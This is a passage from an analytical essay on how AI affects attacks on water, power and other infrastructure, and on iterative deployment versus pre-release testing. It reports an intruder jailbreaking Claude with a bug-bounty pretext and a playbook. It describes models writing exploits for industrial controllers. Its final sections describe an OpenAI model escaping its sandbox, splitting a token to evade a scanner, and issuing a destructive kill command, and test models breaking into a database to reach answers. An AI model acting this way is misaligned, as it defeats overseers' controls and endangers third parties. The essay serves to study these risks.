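The absence of defenders matters more in a long attack than in a short one. If defenders had just a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, an intruder would complete all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. The 5% figure is invented, and a model might learn to avoid notice. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already survey a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. Noticing an intruder also helps only if someone is on duty to respond. An undefended test range may therefore be a fair model of a small town's waterworks, though it is a poor model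 of a national grid operator.

A model makes network separation considerably easier to get past where the separation is weak and nobody is monitoring it, but it doesn't help where no connection exists. Some operators have put controllers directly on the internet, where an attacker can reach them without going through the office network, as happened in recent attacks on US water utilities that Forescout mentions.

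### Knowing what to change

An intruder who reaches a controller may see hundreds of numbered settings with no explanation. To cause harm on purpose, the intruder has to know which one controls, say, the chlorine dose, what value would be dangerous, and how soon somebody would notice. Much of this knowledge is specific to the site. Thapa and colleagues write that techniques from office IT sometimes carry over to OT, but that using them still requires understanding the process, its safety limits and the local engineering. A model can explain a manual in seconds, but it can't tell an intruder how a particular plant differs from the manual unless someone supplies the drawings. The intruder may find those on the office network, and models are good at reading large numbers of documents.

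The security company Frenos tested ten models on this kind of planning, and Sabin reported the results on 21 October 2026. The researchers gave the models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan.

Three of the models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign open-weight model, at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the low scores came from a lack of skill or from refusals. The researchers used a simple setup and think better tools would have raised the scores.

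These percentages measure plans, and a plan that looks complete may fail on real equipment. Sabin's report mentions no simulated defenders. Frenos also sells security to the industries it is warning, which is a reason to want its methods published before relying on the 90% figure.

Forescout used Claude to help adapt an exploit for one controller to a similar model, and tested it on a real device. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that water utilities and other industries use such devices. Claude crashed the second controller, but turning the crash into control of the device took much longer. The first attempts failed, and Claude followed several false leads. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could process more material at once, and told it where in the program to look.

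The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the model got past the main obstacle, it took 12 minutes to go from harmless test code to two working programs on the controller. The team then tried to extend these programs into a tool for controlling the device remotely, and the model destroyed the controller by writing to the wrong part of its memory.

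Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. The test covered one exploit on one device, and Forescout doesn't mention any defenders. The test is weak evidence that models make such attacks easier today, but it isn't good evidence that the attacks will stay hard, because Opus 4.6 was much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

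An attacker who can run code on a controller also needs to know what to do with the pumps it controls. According to Forescout, attackers often don't need an exploit, because many controllers accept ordinary engineering commands from anyone who can reach them. For these devices, understanding the process is a bigger obstacle than the software is.

This barrier protects best against precise sabotage. An attacker who doesn't care what breaks needs less knowledge, and as Sabin notes, even a failed attack can interrupt a service. The controller destroyed in Forescout's laboratory would have been a real loss to a waterworks, whatever the attacker intended.

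### Manual control and safety systems

Plants also have defences that long predate concerns about hacking. Operators can switch a process to manual control and turn a valve by hand. Safety systems monitor quantities such as pressure and temperature and stop the process when one passes a limit. Some are purely mechanical, so an attacker can't disable them through the plant's computers. A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure is high enough.

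Other safety systems run on software, which an attacker may be able to change. In earlier research, Forescout showed that an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge. The work took so much expertise that Forescout advised most organisations not to treat such attacks as a top concern. It now thinks they should reconsider, because AI may reduce the effort. This is a forecast, and the models still needed a lot of expert help in Forescout's own controller test.

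A safety system that shuts down a plant protects the people and machines inside it, but customers still lose their supply. Safety systems are therefore better at preventing explosions than outages. They can still shorten an outage, since engineers can restart an undamaged generator much sooner than they can replace a wrecked one.

Manual control depends on enough trained people being on site and realising that the readings on their screens are false. It also works better in some sectors than others. A hospital can use paper notes for a while, though it will treat fewer patients and make more mistakes. A bank has no manual way to process millions of card payments, so its fallback has to be another computer system, which may share the flaw.

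### The same model in many systems

Operators are also starting to use AI models, which creates a risk even if no attacker uses one. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose staff consult an AI assistant about faults and maintenance. The assistant relies on manuals, fault reports and notices from suppliers, and someone tampers with one of these sources. During an emergency, it recommends a switching operation that looks like normal procedure but is unsafe. An employee who is short of time and tired of alarms follows the advice. Other tools then reuse the false information, which makes the mistake harder to trace.

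The danger grows when many companies use the same model. Suppose each of 100 utilities has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure caused by its own AI system, and these failures are unrelated. On average one utility fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. Now suppose all 100 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year that a single hidden fault disables every copy. The average is still one failure per year, but now all 100 utilities fail at the same time, on average once a century.

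Bales makes a similar argument about accidents. An AI system could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still do more harm, if each mistake brings down a whole interconnected system instead of one part. He gives blackouts and hospital shutdowns as examples. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

Testing may not find the fault in time. Thapa and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training, can pass ordinary tests if the tests never include the situation that triggers it.

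The main protection is to limit what the model may do. It can give advice but not operate switches, or it can act only within narrow limits, with a person's approval and a way to undo the result. These limits tend to weaken in practice, because people come to trust a tool that is usually right and because approval takes time. Employees also use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. The developer controls little of this, and holding a model back from the public doesn't help if the operators are among the selected users. A restricted release meant to protect infrastructure could even put the same model in many control rooms.

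### How one failure spreads

Thapa and colleagues list the ways systems depend on each other, drawing on older research. The dependence can be physical, as when a water pump needs electricity, or run through data, as with the radio network in NIST's example. Two systems may also be in the same place, like a power cable and a telephone cable that cross the same bridge. The last kind, which they call logical, includes links through human decisions, as when customers hear that one bank has failed and rush to withdraw their money from another.

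Whether a failure spreads depends largely on how long it lasts. Hospitals have generators, telephone masts have batteries and towns have water in storage tanks. A power cut that ends before these run out may cause little trouble elsewhere. A longer one shuts down the services that relied on these backups, and repair crews may need some of those services, such as telephones, to restore the power. An attack that does twice as much damage can therefore cause far more than twice the disruption.

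AI could leave people less time to respond to a failure. Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures, which can take hours to spread, with failures that pass between automated systems at the speed of software. They also warn that two automated protection systems could react to each other and make a small disturbance worse. But only 23 of their 226 sources addressed how failures spread between systems, and they call the evidence sparse. The older kinds of dependence between systems are well established, but the idea that AI will make failures spread faster is still mostly a plausible argument.

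Recovery also depends on outside help. After a storm, electricity companies borrow repair crews and spare parts from regions that the storm missed. A flaw in shared software or a shared model can affect many regions at once, so the companies that would normally send help could be dealing with the same failure.

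## What have real attacks on infrastructure shown so far?

As of December 2026, no investigator has published proof that an outsider used AI to cut off a town's power or water. Attackers have used AI to steal government records, look for a way into a water utility's control system, write tools for industrial controllers and break into websites. These cases involve real motives and defenders, which most laboratory tests lack.

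Attacks that affect physical equipment are rare with or without AI. Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The number may grow, because Dragos, an industrial security company, has found that several groups now map the control loops of the plants they enter and learn how to disrupt them, whereas intruders used to just look around.

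### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker who has not been publicly identified broke into several Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the evidence online, including long conversations between the hacker and Anthropic's Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit says the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Among the alleged victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

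The intruder told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because an honest tester has no reason to hide anything. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook. The playbook got past the safeguards, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

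One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos to examine that intrusion, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between control systems and office computers. The intruder hadn't been looking for a control system, and nobody had told Claude anything about industrial equipment, but Claude recognised what the gateway was and rated it a valuable target.

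It then noticed that a single password protected the gateway's login page. It read the supplier's manuals, listed default passwords and others based on the victim, and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control system, so as far as anyone knows, the intruder never controlled a pump or valve.

Claude also wrote the main tool for the rest of the intrusion, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and kept revising it as parts failed. The techniques were all publicly known. Dragos thinks the main effect was speed, since work that would have taken days or weeks took hours. OpenAI's GPT models had a smaller role, sorting the stolen data and writing it up in Spanish.

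In February, OpenAI said that the hacker had tried to use its models in ways that broke its rules, that the models had refused, and that it had banned the accounts. In May, after Dragos published its findings, an OpenAI spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the intruder had carried out the attack with other companies' models, but had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the hacked systems. OpenAI called this kind of analysis "inherently dual use". Both statements could be true if the models refused to attack anything but agreed to summarise files. They are harder to reconcile with Gambit's claim that ChatGPT advised the intruder on how to move through networks and how likely they were to be detected.

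Anthropic said in February that it had investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Its representative said the hacker had kept trying to jailbreak Claude until an attempt worked, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had probes that could disrupt such misuse. Infosecurity Magazine also asked Anthropic about Dragos's findings, but its article doesn't include a reply.

Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published, and Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends, so both companies gain from public alarm. That makes Dragos's more reassuring conclusions easier to believe. It says that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment, and that it does not see autonomous AI attacks on such equipment in its investigations. It is worried about the number of people who could now try. Far more attackers know office IT than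 operational technology, Dragos says, and a model can direct those who know IT towards control systems they would otherwise have overlooked.

### The Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of an "active threat" to Siemens S7 controllers, which run machinery in water, energy, food and chemical plants. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), they report that the attackers use services that catalogue devices on the internet to find controllers with old software or weak passwords. The attackers then use AI to write scripts around snap7, a free code library that can communicate with these controllers. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools, but they can read and change a controller's memory and program.

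The attackers have already read and written data on controllers. The agencies think the attackers are most likely studying the plants, testing their tools and preparing to disrupt something later. The targets include controllers built for safety systems. But the agencies report no damage, name no attacker or model, and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

The agencies also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. This is plausible, but the attackers rely on known flaws, default passwords and a library that anyone can download. Disconnecting a controller from the internet makes it much safer from these scripts, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and is among the agencies' main recommendations.

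The warning came during a wave of attacks on American water systems. Minnesota alone had at least 30 incidents on 26 and 27 July, according to The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that hackers affected water pressure in some towns, where officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. She also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers had caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider supply.

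These attacks are the most likely cases of AI helping to cause a physical disruption, but the evidence does not show that it did. Sabin notes that Siemens-type controllers played a key role in the water attacks, but the agencies do not say that anyone used the AI-written scripts in those attacks. One security executive told her he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Nobody has said publicly which devices the hackers reached in the British plant. US officials had not formally blamed Iran for the water attacks by the time of the warning, and President Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved.

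### Knowing how to break a plant

Attackers who reach a controller often fail to do much with it. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and found that many attempts to tamper with industrial systems were "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Most of the incidents involved phishing, back doors or ransomware. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* explains that in the few that reached machinery, the damage depended on how well the attacker understood the equipment.

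At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched the valves of a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Sending the command was easy, but the intruder also had to know which valve positions would wreck a compressor. The company that handled the response blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. Nothing in the account suggests that the group used AI.

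ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, is much less well made. Its code for spreading on USB sticks works, but a mistake in its check for targets causes it to delete itself. Even without the mistake, the part meant to raise the chlorine level only adds text to a file and can't open a valve.

In Monterrey, Claude explained an industrial gateway to an attacker who didn't know it was there. Help Net Security argues that this began to close this gap, which is true of finding the target. But recognising a gateway takes much less engineering knowledge than destroying a compressor. Claude never saw what was behind the gateway, so the case can't show whether it could have told the attacker which pump to stop. Laboratory tests such as Frenos's suggest that some models could at least write the plan.

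How much this matters depends on why physical attacks are rare. If attackers mainly lack knowledge, a model that teaches them engineering could make such attacks much more common. But they may also lack a motive. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while governments fear retaliation. If he is right, knowing more would change little for the largest groups. Katell Thielemann of Gartner worries more about activists and other determined people, who may want to cause damage but until now have not known how.

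### From a patch to an attack

Outside industrial systems, attackers have given AI more of the work. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, wrote in March that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. In September, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's threat researchers had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November they had found such a system on a server that its operator had left open to the internet.

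Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the system, which Google calls exploit_agent. When the maker of a popular web application issues a patch, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, works out which flaw the patch repaired, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that haven't updated. The flaws it exploits are N-days, meaning that a patch already exists. No person has to approve any step. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that AI is better suited to this work than to finding zero-days because it has to read only two versions of the code and the maker's notes, instead of a whole program.

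The server also held stolen data, tools for guessing passwords and notes in Russian. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites rather than infrastructure such as power stations. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google hasn't said how many organisations were affected, or established that any of the stolen data came from an exploit the system wrote. Google also used the finding to promote its own defensive products. The change since September may also be partly due to luck, since Google learned of the system only because somebody failed to secure a server.

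Attackers have used other AI tools against targets closer to infrastructure. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX is a free tool that coordinates AI agents to test a network's defences. The targets included organisations in finance, health care and energy, but Help Net Security's summary of the alert mentions no outage. Google's researchers say that such tools exploit simple flaws and leave many traces, which makes them easier to catch. They expect that to change and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, foresee sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

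Faster exploits hurt some organisations more than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit without AI, and one day with it. A bank that installs patches within a week used to finish before attackers had an exploit, but is now exposed for up to six days. A plant that takes 180 days was exposed for 150 of them, and is now exposed for 179. The plant is still in far greater danger, but AI has made more difference to the bank, because quick patching no longer fully protects it.

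### The software flaws of October 2026

A run of serious problems in widely used software tested how quickly organisations could respond. Hacktron, a security company, lists five that became public between 16 and 23 October:

| What was wrong | What attackers are known to have done |
|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on | Took over 24 firewalls in one campaign; widespread attempts elsewhere |
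| A flaw in Brotli, a tool for compressing web data | CISA lists it as exploited, but the attempt that one security firm documented failed in all 50 of its laboratory replays |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Installed software that mines cryptocurrency, more than two months after the fix came out |
| A flaw in GitLab, where programmers store code | No reported attacks, though attackers were targeting an earlier GitLab flaw |
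| Weak keys at eMudhra, which issued certificates that vouch for websites | No known misuse |

The PHP flaws matter most here because firewalls also protect control systems. The 24 firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which reported the campaign, found signs that the attacker had used AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Amazon recorded someone trying to exploit PHP on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public, but doesn't know how that person learned of them.

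AI's clearest effect in October was to waste defenders' time. After the PHP patches came out, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security teams had to check each one. Google's researchers complained of a flood of such exploits written by language models. Attackers have to adapt a working PHP exploit to each target. That is still an obstacle for most of them, although Hacktron's own tests suggest that the best models can do it in hours.

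Even a well-publicised patch reached many organisations slowly. The number of exposed machines with the PHP flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one such machine. The flawed code was also in other companies' products. By 28 October the Dutch cyber security agency was tracking 757 products that might contain it, and had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed.

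### Outages, and the models behind the attacks

One public body, the European Commission, has confirmed that an attack involving AI interrupted its services. It said in November that someone had misused a publicly available AI tool to attack it and that it had to take several applications offline, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. The outage affected office IT, with no sign of any effect on physical equipment. The NSA's network failure the same month happened during patching, not an attack.

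Attackers may also have used AI to develop a zero-day exploit that Google reported in May. The code contained long explanatory notes and an invented severity score, which suggested that a language model had written it. Google told CyberScoop it was confident that the model was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's restricted Mythos.

| Case | Models used | Public at the time? | Effect on physical equipment |
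|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Yes | None found |
| Zero-day exploit, May | Unidentified; Google rules out Gemini and Mythos | Unknown | None reported |
| Siemens controllers | Not named | Unknown | Attackers read and changed data; no damage reported |
| exploit_agent | Several, some running on the operator's own computers | Not stated | None reported |
| European Commission | A "publicly available AI tool" | Yes | None reported |

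Investigators have not tied any of these attacks to a model that its developer was withholding. When they could identify the models used, these were ordinary commercial products. The same is true of two earlier cases that Claims Journal mentions. Suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 targets in 2025, and a small group later used widely available AI tools to help break into more than 600 firewalls. To prevent these attacks by withholding models, developers would have had to withhold products that people already used for everyday work.

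### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

A case report can show that an attacker used a model, but the argument for delay depends on what would have happened without that model. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 100 intruders use a newly released model and 12 of them succeed. If 8 of the 12 would have succeeded without any AI, AI made the difference in 4 cases. If 3 of those 4 intruders could have succeeded with another model, withholding the new one would have prevented one successful attack. Case reports can reveal at most the 12 successes. For the attacks described here, nobody knows how many would have succeeded without AI or with another model.

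Some evidence suggests that many attackers would succeed without AI. Since at least March, a group that US officials believe is linked to Iran has been getting into controllers in American water and energy systems without any exploit. It uses the manufacturer's own configuration software to connect to devices that are open to the internet. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. In Monterrey, though, the intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and might never have noticed the gateway without Claude.

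It is just as hard to judge whether attackers can find substitutes for a model. The Monterrey intruder used two companies' models together, and exploit_agent could use several. Banning an account may not stop an attacker for long, because criminals sell stolen access to leading models for between 10 cents and 25 dollars per million tokens. An attacker who switches to a less capable model may still do worse, but no case so far allows a comparison of results before and after a switch.

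The known cases are also an unusual sample. Gambit and Google both relied on material that attackers had left exposed online. A more careful attacker could run an open-weight model on a private computer, delete the telltale comments from the code and leave no sign of AI. Attempts that end when a model refuses to help rarely become public. So the record leaves out some of the most skilled attackers and some cases in which safeguards worked.

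Counting attacks before and after a release would avoid some of these problems, but physical attacks are too rare for the count to show a small change. If the true average is 57 a year and the attacks are unrelated, the total will vary by chance between about 42 and 72 in most years. Real attacks also come in clusters, as in Minnesota, which makes the yearly totals vary even more. A model that led to five more physical attacks a year, even ones that each left a town without water, could therefore go unnoticed in the statistics for years.

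## What does release teach that testing beforehand cannot?

The effect of a release might not appear in statistics on physical attacks for years. But within weeks, a developer can learn other things from how the model is used, such as what people try to do with it and where its safeguards fail. Iterative deployment relies on these early lessons. A developer releases a series of improving models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

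Supporters of gradual release argue that people misuse real models in ways experts did not predict, and that tests miss failures that appear only in long or unusual use. They also argue that society adapts more easily to many small changes than to one large one, and that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. If they are right, keeping models in the laboratory until they look safe is less careful than it seems, because the developer will one day release something very powerful to people who have never used anything like it, with safeguards that no real attacker has tried to defeat.

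### Two accounts of GPT-2

OpenAI, the company most closely associated with the idea, explained its reasoning in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used to expect artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at all intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, earlier, weaker systems would be useful mainly for practice, and a developer should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now gives this as its reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. It has since come to expect a steady series of models, each similar enough to the last for experience with one to help with the next. It concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

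Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 discussions and disputes this history. He says that nobody based the decision on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In his view, GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in increments and shared lessons at each step. OpenAI released progressively larger versions between February and November 2019, which fits his account better than the company's.

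Brundage cares about the history because of what it implies for later decisions. If OpenAI's caution in 2019 was a mistake, anyone who wants to hold back a new model looks alarmist and needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without that evidence, he says, the company will "just keep shipping". Releasing models in small steps doesn't require placing this burden of proof on people who urge caution. A developer can still ask for good evidence of safety before each step.

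In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Critics at the time wanted OpenAI to release the full model at once, before anyone knew what people would do with it. OpenAI couldn't recall the smaller versions it had already published, but it could have stopped before the next one. thezvi supports iterative deployment for current models, as long as developers also use it to work out when to stop.

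### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to outside developers and researchers through a programming interface, starting with a small group. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) describes the results of the first two years.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and for malware written with Codex, its programming model. It found and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

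OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because propagandists had traditionally written long articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, were the greater danger. It could hardly have learned this by testing the model alone, because it depended on what users wanted.

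Existing tests were also a poor guide to real misuse. Some measured only one kind of bias, while others grouped all offensive text as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although the problems arose in free-form text. In response, OpenAI built new tests and automatic filters, and used the filters to clean the training data for later models. Experience with one model helped improve the next, which is consistent with the argument for iterative deployment.

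This is OpenAI's assessment of its own policy, and it includes no count of the harm done while the company was learning. None of the lessons concern infrastructure. Learning them also risked little harm, since a spam campaign is a nuisance that a developer can spot in its own records and stop by closing an account.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objects that gradual rollouts can expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. He told Nolan that this amounts to "reckless experimenting on the public". People who received GPT-3 spam hadn't agreed to an experiment either, but they could delete the spam. Chaudhry's objection is much stronger when people could lose their water supply.

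OpenAI concedes part of his point and doesn't propose to learn about every danger by releasing models to the public. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's 2025 statement also envisages testing very risky models in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies that a model has produced. The remaining dispute is over how much risk is acceptable at release and who decides.

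### Lessons from attacks on infrastructure

Developers have learned something about risks to infrastructure from public use, but victims were harmed in the process. The Monterrey break-in showed that Claude would point an intruder towards an industrial gateway, and that an intruder could use a detailed playbook to get past its safeguards. Anthropic has since added protections that may help the next utility that is attacked, but the intruder had already taken government records.

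Developers could have learned some of this in a laboratory, without a victim. Anthropic's testers could have put a gateway on a simulated office network and watched what Claude did with it. Frenos and Forescout later studied models' knowledge of industrial equipment this way, and the only damage was to one controller. Tests reveal much less about what attackers want and how they work. The Monterrey intruder used one company's models to break in and another's to sort the stolen files, which neither developer would have seen by testing its own product.

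A developer also learns only from the misuse it can see. A request to explain the protocol of a Siemens controller looks the same whether it comes from an engineer or a saboteur. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, as some of the models in the attack system exploit_agent did, the developer can't see how it is used.

thezvi therefore distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment, and thinks that a developer can responsibly move faster with a closed model because it has better options if something goes wrong. It also gets better information. An open release is the hardest kind to correct, and it tells the developer the least about what needs correcting.

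### Why tests miss faults

Some faults are too rare for any practical amount of testing to find reliably. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 uses, a developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. After a million uses by the public, it will have appeared about ten times. Release is an efficient way to find such a fault in a program that drafts letters, but finding it this way in a program that controls pumps would mean about ten accidents.

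A limited trial can find many of the same faults as a wide release. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted partners in the summer of 2026, until the US Commerce Department cleared a wide release. If 20 partners each gave a model 500 tasks a day (an invented figure), it would complete 300,000 in a month, and the chance of seeing the imagined fault at least once would be 95%. But vetted partners don't attack the model, and they may all use it for similar work. They could easily miss a fault that appears only when someone provokes it, or only in a kind of plant that none of them runs.

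Other faults go unnoticed because the tests are too short. A model may follow an instruction for ten minutes but lose track of it after ten hours, and a developer that tests only ten-minute tasks won't see this failure in testing.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Simulated networks tend to be small and tidy, without much of the clutter on a real company's computers, and the task often leads straight to a goal. A model that behaved well only when it saw such signs would pass every test that contained them. Running more of the same tests can reveal a rare fault, but it wouldn't reveal this behaviour. The developer would have to make its tests harder to tell from real work, or monitor real work directly. Monitoring could also fail if the model recognised that it was being monitored.

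For this reason, developers also look at a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from what a model writes and does. Cheating is easier to catch when the model's reasoning includes a plan to cheat, but a monitor that depends on finding such plans will detect less if models stop writing them down.

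Outsiders have begun to examine this at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will look for evidence that models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions, including during internal use, and assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are simply unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the work but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

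David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in the autumn, agrees with defenders of iterative deployment that tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release. They see this as a reason to learn from use, but he rejects that approach. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his argument that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that, until the problem is solved, models will become more dangerous as they get smarter. The Israeli news site ynet reports that he fears autonomous agents will work nonstop like teams of hostile hackers and paralyse infrastructure such as hospitals.

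The chance of at least one serious failure grows over a series of releases. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. If each launch carried a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure across 12 launches would be 46%. The 5% is invented, and lessons from each launch should lower the risk for the next, though that depends on how much the models change in between.

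### The long-running model of 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes the best-documented case of use revealing what tests had missed. The case involves an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When staff began using the model for other work, under monitoring, it did things that the company's tests had not revealed.

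Earlier models usually stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub.

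In another case, the model tried to access solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

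A safeguard that judges one action at a time is badly suited to such behaviour, because each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays were imperfect, since the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

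In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out before taking effect. On a researcher's machine it might have destroyed some unsaved work, but on a server holding a hospital's patient records it could cause an outage. OpenAI's use of the model in its own offices is therefore weak evidence of how serious the model's mistakes would be in a control room.

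The episode supports a period of limited use before release, not release itself, although OpenAI presents it as support for iterative deployment. No outsider had access to the model, employees found the faults under monitoring, and the company could cut off access at once. The case also shows that OpenAI's tests could have been better. The GitHub episode happened during an evaluation that, unlike the usual ones, gave the model a long task with realistic tools. OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is surely right, but it is consistent with wanting developers to do more before release.

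Even limited use had consequences outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless and perhaps even useful, but if an exploit had leaked instead, OpenAI could not have recalled it either.

OpenAI disclosed a much worse case the following day. Models that the public couldn't use, running without their usual safeguards, had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. One of the models was more capable than anything on sale. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares this to a new aircraft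 that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

People outside OpenAI could not learn from the GitHub episode straight away. Transformer calculates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose it, and celebrated the same model's mathematics in the meantime. Other developers, and the operators who might buy similar models, can learn from a company's internal use only when the company decides to publish what happened.

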